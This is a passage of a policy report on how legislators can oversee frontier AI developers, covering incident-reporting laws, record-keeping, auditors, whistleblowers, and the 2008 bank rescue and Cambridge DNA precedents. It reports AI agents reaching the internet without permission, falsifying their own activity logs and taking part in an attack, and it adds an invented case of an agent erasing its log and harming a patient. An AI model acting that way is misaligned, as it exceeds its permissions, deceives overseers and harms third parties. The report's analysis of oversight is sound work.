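Lieu and Moran's bill would lengthen the delay in two ways. The secretary could act only after an incident had occurred, and the company would have 15 days to report it after becoming aware of it. If OpenAI became aware on 20 July, when it made that connection, its report would have been due on 4 August. If the 15 days had started when a team noticed forbidden internet access in late May, the report would have been due by mid-June, weeks before the attack. The timing therefore depends largely on whether the law counts a warning sign in training as an incident.

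The FRONTIER Act comes closer to solving this. The secretary could act on a risk before any harm occurred, and licensed verifiers would have to refer an imminent risk within 72 hours. But the secretary would still depend on someone inside or close to the company recognising the danger.

### Services that depend on the model

An order to stop a released model also affects its users. Anthropic said in June that Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people. Greenberg Traurig warned that some businesses could lose a service without having chosen Fable, because their systems switched automatically to the newest model. Customers could still use Anthropic's older models, but a business might have had to check security and contracts before switching.

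Lieu and Moran's bill is more careful than Section 8 about services that depend on a model. The agency writing its rules would have to consider the danger to critical infrastructure and whether a company should be able to slow a model down, disable one ability or move users to an earlier version. After an order, the company would have to notify users as far as practicable. Section 8 also allows limited orders like these, but it does not require the secretary to consider or warn dependent services.

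The objection is much weaker against stopping a training run, because few people outside the company depend on a model that is still in training. An order at that stage disrupts the public less than an order after release, but to use one, officials must know the run is under way and be able to see the company's records of it.

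## Records that developers and officials must keep

After an accident or an emergency order, a committee or court has to work out what staff at the company noticed and when, which tests they had run, who decided to carry on and whether anyone objected. People forget and change jobs, so most of the answers have to come from records they made at the time.

Those records are easy to lose. OpenAI's staff wiped the agents' message board by accident in July 2026. The agents had also falsified their own activity logs, as Rosenbacke and colleagues note, so an investigator with a complete set of logs could still have reached the wrong conclusion.

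### Four kinds of record

| Record | Examples | What an inquiry can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical logs and weights | Commands the model ran, its network connections, saved copies of its weights | What the model did, and whether it would do it again |
| Safety assessments | Test plans, results, estimates of dangerous abilities | What the company knew about the model, and what it had left untested |
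| Decisions and dissent | Approvals, written objections and the replies to them | Who let the work continue, and who had warned against it |
| The government's reasons | Findings behind an order, notes on a report that led to no action | What officials knew, and why they acted or held back |

Developers save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training. An investigator can restart the model from one of these copies, recreate the conditions in which it misbehaved and see whether it does so again. A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per weight. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte a month, a company could store a hundred copies for $4,000 a month, so cost is a poor reason to delete them. Security is a better reason, because each extra copy could be stolen.

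Decisions are hard to reconstruct because managers often make them in meetings and by phone. The government has the same problem. Members of Congress could have learned from a dated June note which office had evaluated the risk before Commerce restricted Anthropic's models.

### What the three state laws require

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and a substantial amendment on 27 March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Illinois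 Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*, 2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the ordinary report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
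| First yearly summary for the legislature | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from the discovery of the incident. Under New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72-hour deadline can start running earlier, when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot delay its report by postponing a formal finding.

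The report can be short. All three states ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The reporting form also has to show whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. The developer does not have to attach logs or test results, and may correct the report later.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California, a company can set a different reasonable schedule by writing to the emergency office, while in New York the state must agree to any change. Illinois will require the frameworks from 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of its law takes effect (Crowell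 & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*).

These laws require companies to keep few records. A developer that blacks out part of a published document must keep the full text for five years. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that passed its first chamber, also requires the company to keep outside auditors' unredacted reports for as long as the model is in use and five years after that. None of these rules requires a developer to keep its training logs, saved weights or internal messages.

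Other law fills part of the gap, since an American company that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence and a court can penalise it for failing to. But that duty usually begins when someone can foresee a legal claim, which may be weeks after the first warning sign.

A company also has a financial reason to file. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to report an incident, and New York up to $3 million for a repeat violation. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but neither state's fines apply to them.

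### European documentation rules

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep an up-to-date technical file on how they trained and tested each model and how much computing power they used. The EU's AI Office can ask to see it. Providers of models with systemic risk must also document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". These duties began in August 2025, although models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply.

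A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets more exact deadlines. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm to health within 15. They also agree to keep safety documentation for ten years after a model's release and records of serious incidents for at least five years. Meta declined to sign when the code came out, but the Act's duties still apply to it.

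The European rules apply mainly to models that companies put on the EU market. A research model that never leaves the company, like those behind the Hugging Face attack, may therefore fall outside them. The European Parliament receives periodic reviews of how the Act is working, but the Act does not entitle it to individual incident reports.

### Incidents that hurt nobody

Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a thief copied an entire frontier model and nobody had yet been hurt, those provisions would not require the developer to tell California.

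The condition was added late. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists it among the amendments and describes it as limiting some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". New York's legislature had passed a broader definition, which a spokesman for the bill's author said could include "events that haven't yet led to harm", according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. The 2026 amendment replaced that definition with California's, which Illinois's bill also used.

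A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, even if nobody is injured. This requirement applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk". It could cover agents that falsify their logs, but the developer makes the first judgement about whether the risk has increased enough to require a report.

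One argument for the narrower definition is that agents in training often break minor restrictions, so an emergency office without AI engineers could receive thousands of reports it could not sort. Thefts of model weights should be rare, however, and a theft is clearly serious even before anyone is injured. A legislature could remove the injury condition for theft and set a higher threshold for loss of control, such as a model reaching a computer outside the company.

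### What the two federal bills would add

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would drop the injury condition for both theft and loss of control. A developer would have to report an incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The bill does not define loss of control, so companies and officials would probably disagree about when the 72 hours began.

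The bill would also require a developer that redacted a published report to send Commerce the full version, whereas the state laws only require the developer to keep it. The very largest developers and the licensed bodies that verify their safety measures would have to keep each assessment and its supporting materials for at least five years. Those materials would include any training logs a verifier had relied on, but developers could still delete logs that no verifier had used.

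The AI Kill Switch Act allows 15 days for an incident report. It is the only one of these American texts that expressly requires a company to preserve a model's weights and telemetry, the measurements a running system records automatically. But in the text before the US House of Representatives, that duty begins only when the homeland security secretary issues an emergency order, and the bill sets no retention period.

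Congress had passed neither bill by early December 2026.

A federal law could also reduce what state legislators learn. SB 53 allows California's emergency office to accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule, even if developers don't have to send California anything under that rule. New York's law has a similar provision but requires developers to send the state a copy of each federal report at the same time. If Congress adopted the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour rule, New York's officials would still get the reports, but California's might not. The bill's ban on new state reporting duties could also end New York's copy requirement, depending on how courts read the word "new".

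### What reaches legislators and the public

In all three states, legislators are entitled only to a yearly summary with "anonymized and aggregated information" about incidents. The FRONTIER Act would give Congress the same from 1 January 2028. A summary can show whether reports are increasing, but not whether a particular company ignored a warning, which is what a committee usually wants to investigate.

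Anonymity is also difficult with so few frontier developers. Suppose officials receive two reports in a year, one about an attack already in the news. If the summary describes both incidents, readers will recognise the company in at least one. To prevent that, officials may remove so much detail that legislators learn only that there were two incidents.

The summary can also arrive late. If the emergency office reviewed a report on 2 January, legislators might wait almost a year to learn that the report existed.

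Officials can tell legislators sooner if they choose to. California's emergency office or attorney general may send an individual report to the legislature, after strongly considering any risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Illinois's bill gave its officials the same option. New York's office may share reports with "other governmental entities". The FRONTIER Act has no such provision for incident reports, and Congress receives individual cases only when the secretary issues an emergency order. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the secretary to name the company in a report to Congress, also only after an order.

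Journalists and researchers will see less, because each of the three states exempts incident reports from its freedom of information law. Illinois's bill also exempted auditors' notes and working papers. The AI Kill Switch Act would exempt any non-public information that a company submits, overriding state, local and tribal disclosure laws. The FRONTIER Act exempts the verifiers' reports and supporting materials, but to withhold incident reports the government would have to rely on existing exemptions, such as the one for confidential business information.

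An exemption from the federal Freedom of Information Act does not authorize an agency to withhold information from Congress. A committee could still ask Commerce for a report and subpoena it if Commerce refused, but only if the committee knew the report existed.

Companies also decide what to black out in the documents they publish. They must describe the kind of material they removed and justify removing it, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act provide no special procedure for challenging a redaction. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials and participating state attorneys general could ask Commerce to review redactions in a verifier's report, and Commerce would have 30 days to decide. Legislators could not request a review, but extending that right to the chair and senior minority member of each responsible committee would be a small change.

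### Keeping secrets without hiding the case

California's legislature had to justify its exemption because the state constitution protects public access to government records. It found that incident reports may contain information that could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". This is plausible, since a report might describe a security hole that the company has not yet fixed or a method that another attacker could copy. Companies may also write more candidly if competitors and claimants' lawyers cannot request the report.

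The reasons for secrecy apply to some parts of a report more than others, and many weaken with time. The date of an incident, its category and the name of the company rarely help an attacker. A description of a security hole becomes much less dangerous once the hole is fixed. A legislature could therefore send the short incident form to a few designated members within days, let them question officials in a closed session, and set a date on which the rest of the report becomes public unless an official gives a written reason to keep it secret longer.

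Hashes can reveal changes to records that nobody outside the company has read. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file of any size, and changing a single character of the file changes the code. A developer could send an agency the hash of each day's training logs and keep the logs. If an inquiry obtained the logs a year later, it could check them against the hashes to see whether anyone had altered them since the hashes were sent.

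A matching hash does not show that the log was complete or accurate to begin with, and a hash cannot restore a deleted file. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend that the system monitoring an agent write the log, never the agent itself. Using both hashing and separate logging would make it harder for the agent to falsify the log and for the company to rewrite it later.

### A record of who decided

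The statutes concentrate on models and incidents. In their October paper, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a record of the decision itself, which the company would write before acting on it. It would set out

- whose evidence the company relied on;
- any objection that someone made in advance, and that person's name;
- the person who made the decision;
- whether anyone could still halt or reverse it;
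- the outcome, which the company would add later.

The decision-maker would have to be a named person, because a committee can easily leave nobody answerable for the result. The challenger's pay and promotion could not depend on the outcome. The record would show whether the decision-maker had accepted, overridden or ignored the challenge. It would cover the final release and earlier choices, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. That last category could have covered the warning signs that OpenAI's staff saw in May.

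An outside supervisor would read the whole record, while the public would see a summary naming the decision-maker. The supervisor would keep challengers' names confidential so that junior staff could object more safely. The company could keep parts of the record secret for a stated reason and period, but could not hide that the record existed. Under the paper's proposal, supervisors would also record their own decisions not to act. The state laws have no equivalent requirement; officials must review incident reports but need not write down their conclusions.

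The paper lists several weaknesses in its proposal. A record changes little unless a bad decision has consequences, but if those consequences are too personal, people may choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing very sick patients. The paper therefore proposes judging a decision by the evidence and warnings available at the time, even if it turned out badly. It also acknowledges that some failures will not trace back to one person, and that a record does not help when a system acts faster than anyone can respond. A company could also adopt the form and write up the challenge after the decision.

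Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. The paper supports the idea mainly with comparisons, such as surgeons' consent forms and auditors' signatures, and asserts without measurements that signing slows none of these professions down. Keeping the records need not take a developer much time. If 300 recorded decisions led up to a release and each record took four hours of staff time, that would be 1,200 hours, or about 30 working weeks for one person. Waiting for a qualified challenger could cause more delay than writing the records.

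### An invented incident, day by day

Suppose that in March 2027 a very large developer is further training a model it already sells in the United States and Europe. Its training has used more than 10^26 operations. All three state laws are in force. For comparison, suppose the two federal bills have also taken effect as introduced.

| Day | What happens | Reports this could require |
|---|---|---|
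| 0 | An agent connects to an outside computer without permission. The engineer on duty classes it as minor. | None in the three states. FRONTIER Act by day 3, if this counts as loss of control. AI Kill Switch Act by day 15, if the agent was pursuing an unintended goal. |
| 3 | Maya, an engineer on another team, finds that the agent erased lines from its own log. She asks a manager to stop the run. The manager refuses by telephone. | New York and Illinois by day 6 and California by day 18, if the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. FRONTIER Act by day 6. AI Kill Switch Act by day 18. |
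| 7 | The company's computers automatically delete the network records from day 0. | None |
| 9 | A firm that supplies prescription software to clinics reports a break-in. The developer traces it to the agent. | The EU's AI Office by day 14, under the code of practice |
| 12 | The firm learns that a patient received the wrong dose on day 8 and was injured, and tells the developer. | New York and Illinois by day 15 and California by day 27, for loss of control causing injury |

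If other patients were still in danger on day 12, the developer would also have to alert an appropriate authority by day 13.

A cautious company would report to New York and Illinois on day 6, two days before the patient's injury. A company that considered the deception less serious could wait until day 15, a week after the injury, to tell any state, and both companies could argue that they had followed the law.

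The deletion on day 7 is the hardest problem to fix. The developer does not know then it has harmed anyone, so it may not expect a lawsuit. The AI Kill Switch Act would not help, because the secretary could not order the company to preserve anything before learning of the incident and might not receive a report until day 15. A FRONTIER Act report on day 3 would reach Commerce in time, but that bill would not require the company to save the records. A legislature could require developers to keep all logs from frontier training for at least 90 days and to stop automatic deletion as soon as anyone inside the company reports a possible incident.

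Unless officials shared the reports earlier, legislators in California and New York would see the case counted in a total in January 2028, about ten months later. Illinois legislators might not see it until January 2029.

An inquiry would still have the software firm's records and the developer's brief reports. It would probably not learn exactly what the agent did on day 0, and Maya and the manager might give different accounts of their telephone call. Under the proposal by Rosenbacke and colleagues, Maya's objection and the manager's reply would be written down and dated. The manager could still have let the run continue, but the company would struggle to claim that it first had reason to suspect an incident on day 9, because its own record would show what it knew on day 3.

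## Auditors, inspectors and whistleblowers

Legislators cannot watch every training run, so they depend on people closer to the work to notice and report trouble. In the invented incident, Maya and her manager knew by day 3 that an agent had erased part of its own log, but legislators might not have seen the case until the following year, as part of a total.

An auditor works under contract, usually for the company it examines, and writes a report on a specified question. An inspector works for the government and has a legal right to enter and demand records. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, stations inspectors permanently at nuclear power plants. An inspector general examines a government agency from within and reports to both Congress and the agency's head. A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger without being asked, often against the employer's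 wishes. No US agency has a general right to inspect the training of frontier models, so Congress relies mostly on evaluators the companies invite and on employees willing to risk their jobs.

### Following the plan and having a good one

A compliance audit checks whether a company followed its safety plan, while an adequacy assessment checks whether the plan is good enough. If a company's plan commits it to one test of hacking ability before each release, the company will pass a compliance audit by running that test, even if its agents can reach the internet during training, months before any release. Only an adequacy assessment would reveal this flaw in the plan.

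The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would require yearly compliance audits for developers in its upper two tiers. Only the largest would also need an independent verification organisation to assess adequacy. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supports mandatory audits for all frontier developers, according to the Associated Press.

Judging adequacy is much harder. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science does not yet support the talk of "auditing", because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models to do well on those tests without making them safer.

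The bill's standard would also let developers omit worthwhile safeguards, because it would treat safeguards as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $10 billion and an expected loss of $8 billion, and a $100 million safeguard would halve that loss. The model would pass without the safeguard, even though adding it would reduce the expected loss by $4 billion. Congress could fix this by also requiring any safeguard that reduces the expected harm by more than it costs.

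### The FRONTIER Act's verification organisations

An organisation applying for a licence would submit its methods, its staff's qualifications and its procedure for getting faults corrected. The under secretary for AI security would have to find that the organisation was independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan was adequate to ensure acceptable safeguards. If Cotra is right about the science, few applicants could honestly meet that test today.

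The largest developers would not have to hire a licensed organisation until a year after the under secretary licensed the first one able to take the work, and the bill sets no deadline for that licence. A strict under secretary could therefore delay the whole system. Even if the under secretary took the full 180 days to write the rules and granted a licence the same day, developers would have about 18 months from the bill's enactment. Congress could set a fixed date and allow provisional licences until better methods exist.

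Once hired, the organisation could see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems, including models the company used only internally. The developer could impose narrow security rules, and the organisation would have to disclose any material limit on its access. It would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not soften the findings first. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives then sets these deadlines:

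| Step | After a regular report | After new information overturns an earlier finding |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation reports | At least every six months | Within 7 days of its conclusion |
| Developer describes its corrections | Within 14 days | Within 7 days |
| Organisation gives a signed opinion on them | Within 7 more days | Within 7 more days |
| Developer sends the opinion to the under secretary | By day 30 | By day 21 |

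These deadlines are for describing corrections, so a developer could meet all of them by stating what it intended to do, even if the organisation then called those intentions inadequate. The under secretary would have to set rules for when a correction was mandatory, and those rules could be weak.

The organisation would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary within 72 hours of concluding that the risk existed, which might be weeks after it first suspected one. It would have no duty to refer a case in which the safeguards were inadequate but the danger was not yet imminent.

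The bill would also protect licensed organisations from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. A hospital that lost its computer systems could recover nothing from the organisation if nobody was killed or seriously injured, even if the organisation had lied.

Some immunity makes sense because a catastrophe could cost far more than any assessor could pay or insure against, and qualified groups might refuse the work without protection. But the bill grants more immunity than this requires. Congress could cap an assessor's liability for carelessness and still let victims sue over deliberate falsehoods for any kind of loss.

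Legislators would not automatically receive the assessments. They could read the redacted versions that companies published, or ask Commerce for the full ones. The Government Accountability Office would report yearly on the number of licensed organisations, their capacity and any threats to their independence. Its first report would be due a year after enactment, possibly before any organisation had completed an assessment.

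### Who chooses and pays the assessor

A developer would choose its own verification organisation from those with a licence. An organisation that wrote harsh reports could lose the contract and have few other places to find work, because few companies are large enough to need verification. The bill's verification section does not stop a developer from changing organisations after a bad report.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied a similar conflict in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired private auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and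 the factories cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which mattered most. Smoke is also easier to remeasure than a model's hidden goals. Still, Congress could adopt random assignment and central payment, since neither depends on the science of measurement. The FRONTIER Act already charges large developers a registration fee, and a similar fee could pay for assessors whom Commerce assigns.

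As written, the bill relies on weaker protections. A compliance auditor and the developer could not hold a financial interest in each other, and payment could not depend on the result. The section on verification organisations does not repeat the payment rule and leaves conflicts of interest to the under secretary. An organisation could lose its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had found the fault and recommended a sufficient correction. This gives it a reason to be strict, though the penalty may come only after something has gone wrong.

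METR avoids the payment problem by relying on donations. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, by Chan and Huamani, reports that METR charges no fee for evaluations, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them. But a company can still decide which evaluators to let in. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and notes that the company can revoke METR's authority at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

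METR's published work suggests that these ties have not made it timid. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. Gyges has a stronger case about authority. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank supervisor can order changes. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that bank supervision also began by agreement and became binding only when legislatures wrote it into law.

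### What METR could see at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues at length that misaligned models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It claims, among other things, that the models probably lacked strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment was unlikely and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the section's argument for METR in October. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, so they could judge whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from the evidence it described but could not check that evidence against the company's logs. Anthropic could veto the review or cut any part of it, but made no cuts. METR made small changes after Anthropic commented but kept its conclusions.

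The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low in July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less trust in the safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their agreement therefore offers little reassurance about later models, which may be more capable.

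The public version of the report left out examples that led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A legislator who read only that version would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring.

In a separate project, METR studied internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This time Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). METR could disclose that it had relied on the missing material, and it listed which kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss.

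ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the details would show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the danger. That is a plausible reason to withhold the evidence from the public, but a weak reason to withhold it from a few legislators in a closed session.

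METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on the same access. It agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Even deciding whether a company has reached a limit in its own plan can therefore require judgement, so a compliance audit will not always give a clear answer.

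Anthropic has given six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk staff, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They still cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can no longer veto METR's findings on risks, but it can still require narrow cuts, which METR may criticise in public. Evaluators with the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access still need permission to publish.

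OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six inside the company for four months to examine whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' intentions. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. The rule guards against publishing rumours, but an employee whose warning rests on a private conversation may need another way to reach the government.

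### What employees may report, and to whom

Employees often speak publicly only after they have left. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi recounts that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and called for a stronger safety culture. A critic who resigns can no longer be fired but also loses access to new evidence. Whistleblower laws try to protect people while they are still employed.

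California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing or silencing certain employees who report danger. The main federal proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced in May 2025. The FRONTIER Act would create a confidential reporting channel, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office mentions no protection against retaliation.

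| | SB 53 (law) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and independent contractors | Any member of the public may report, without job protection |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A security lapse that could let someone steal AI technology, a breach of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | A critical safety incident |
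| Who may receive it outside the company | The state attorney general or a federal authority | Regulators, law enforcement, or any member or committee of Congress | The under secretary, and state attorneys general who opt in |

SB 53 might not cover Maya. She worked on another team and came across the erased log by chance, so the company could argue that managing such risks was not her job. Grassley's bill would cover her whatever her role. Like the other pending bills, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

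SB 53 also requires large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous warnings, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report to their directors every quarter. This could get a warning past an unhelpful manager, though the company would still be investigating itself.

SB 53's list of recipients does not include state legislators, and the law does not define "federal authority", so an employee could not be sure that the term covered members of Congress. California's general whistleblower law also protects employees who give information to a public body conducting an investigation or hearing, but only if they reasonably believe that the information reveals a breach of the law. A legislative committee could therefore protect some witnesses by opening a formal inquiry, though not an employee who wanted to report a dangerous but legal practice.

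The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of companies with listed shares if they tell a member of Congress about suspected securities fraud. Such fraud might include misleading investors about a serious safety problem.

A single employee may see only part of a project or misunderstand it. The FRONTIER Act would require the under secretary to review incident reports from developers but would make reviewing those from the public optional. A better rule would require a quick first look at every employee's report and let the under secretary pass credible ones to the verification organisation, which could check them against the company's records.

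### The overseers of the 2008 bank rescue

On 20 September 2008, five days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the US Treasury sent Congress a three-page proposal. It would have authorized the treasury secretary to spend up to $700 billion on troubled mortgage assets and barred courts and agencies from reviewing his decisions. The House rejected a longer version on 29 September. Congress passed a revised version on 3 October that provided for several overseers.

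The Special Inspector General for the Troubled Asset Relief Program, the US financial bailout of 2008, could audit the programme, subpoena documents and investigate crimes. The Congressional Oversight Panel, whose five members the party leaders in Congress chose, also oversaw the programme. It could hold hearings and request official data but could not issue subpoenas, and it had to report every month.

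The panel and the Special Inspector General both produced information that Treasury had not volunteered. In February 2009 the panel estimated that Treasury had paid $254 billion for assets worth about $176 billion. The $78 billion gap showed that Treasury had paid well above market value, but it was a poor guide to the final cost because the government later made a profit on its bank investments overall. That October the Special Inspector General reported that officials had publicly described the first nine banks as healthy while privately worrying about some of them.

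The inspector general, Neil Barofsky, also urged Treasury to make banks explain how they were using the money. When Treasury declined, his office wrote to more than 360 banks, and all of them replied. Its later criminal investigations led to hundreds of convictions.

Neither overseer could stop a payment. On 9 January 2009 the panel complained that Treasury had not answered many of its questions. Six days later the Senate declined to block the second half of the money, partly because the incoming Obama administration had promised to run the programme differently.

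The overseers also started late. Barofsky took office on 15 December, 73 days after the law passed, and by then Treasury had committed $125 billion to nine large banks. If Congress waited for an AI emergency before creating a similar office, a 45-day order could expire before the new inspector arrived. The inspector would also need a statutory right to enter AI companies and examine their records, because developers that had taken no rescue money would have less reason than the banks to answer an inspector's letter.

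## City councils, advisory boards and international panels

A standing council already has members and rules when trouble starts, unlike the overseers of the 2008 bank rescue. Its powers depend on whether it can make binding decisions or only advise. A city council can refuse a building permit or order a laboratory to stop work, while an advisory panel can only advise whoever holds such powers, and they are usually free to ignore it.

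### Recombinant DNA in Cambridge, 1976 and 1977

The fullest example of a local council facing feared harm from new research is that of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT. The research, on recombinant DNA, joined genetic material from different organisms, often inside bacteria. In the mid-1970s, scientists disagreed about whether an altered microbe could escape from a laboratory and make people ill.

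Cambridge Mayor Alfred Vellucci learned from a newspaper in June 1976 that Harvard planned a new laboratory for recombinant DNA experiments, according to *From Controversy to Cure*. He chaired a packed public hearing on 23 June, the same day the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a federal research agency, released its safety guidelines for these experiments. The guidelines graded laboratories by how securely they contained microbes, with P4 as the strictest level.

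Vellucci wanted a two-year moratorium. After a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on only P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council later extended it by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*.

The council also asked for a review board and left the city manager, James Sullivan, to choose the members. In a letter (City of Cambridge, 1976), Sullivan explained that he had rejected a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would have spent their time trying to win over the neutral members. He had also rejected a board of biologists because the dispute was among biologists, and few of them were still neutral. He chose local residents instead. The city's health commissioner chaired the board, and the members included a former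 mayor, a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases and a nun from a local hospital.

The board could ask Harvard and MIT for laboratory plans and for reports from their internal safety committees. With Sullivan's approval, it could hire scientific consultants. Sullivan also asked the universities to invite the health commissioner to every committee meeting and to send the city the minutes.

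Members met twice a week for four months and heard both sides as a jury would, according to Cambridge Day. None of them had done biological research. In December they agreed that the experiments should go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some local additions.

The council passed an ordinance on 7 February 1977, seven months after it had imposed the pause by a single vote. This time the vote was 9–0. Vellucci had proposed a complete ban and lost, then voted for the ordinance, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*. City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines binding on every such experiment in the city. It also required institutions to

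- write a safety manual and train all laboratory staff;
- use specially weakened host microbes for work at the P3 level;
- test the resulting organisms for resistance to common antibiotics;
- try to monitor whether the microbes survived inside laboratory workers;
- investigate unusual illnesses among those workers and report them to the health commissioner.

A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee reviewed every research proposal and visited the laboratories. Each university's safety committee had to include an outsider the city had approved. The fine for breaking the rules was $200 a day, which a university could easily afford, but the health commissioner could also close the laboratory. Experiments in the most hazardous class remained illegal in Cambridge.

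When the research became a business, the council took up the subject again. In 1980 it revived the review board to study commercial manufacture (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*), and the next year it extended the rules to private companies. The biohazards committee is still in the city's code as the Cambridge Biosafety Committee. Many biotechnology companies have since grown up in the city, according to an American Public Health Association conference abstract (APHA, 2000). The ordinance evidently did not drive them away, although the universities were a strong reason to stay.

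### What worked in Cambridge, and where AI differs

The Cambridge council stopped only the more dangerous experiments, and Harvard had not yet built its laboratory, so the pause disrupted research much less than a general ban would have. The council also asked the board to decide, before work resumed, whether the new NIH guidelines were strict enough for the city and what to add to them, so the board did not have to invent safety rules for genetics. The universities had good reason to cooperate because the council could close their laboratories.

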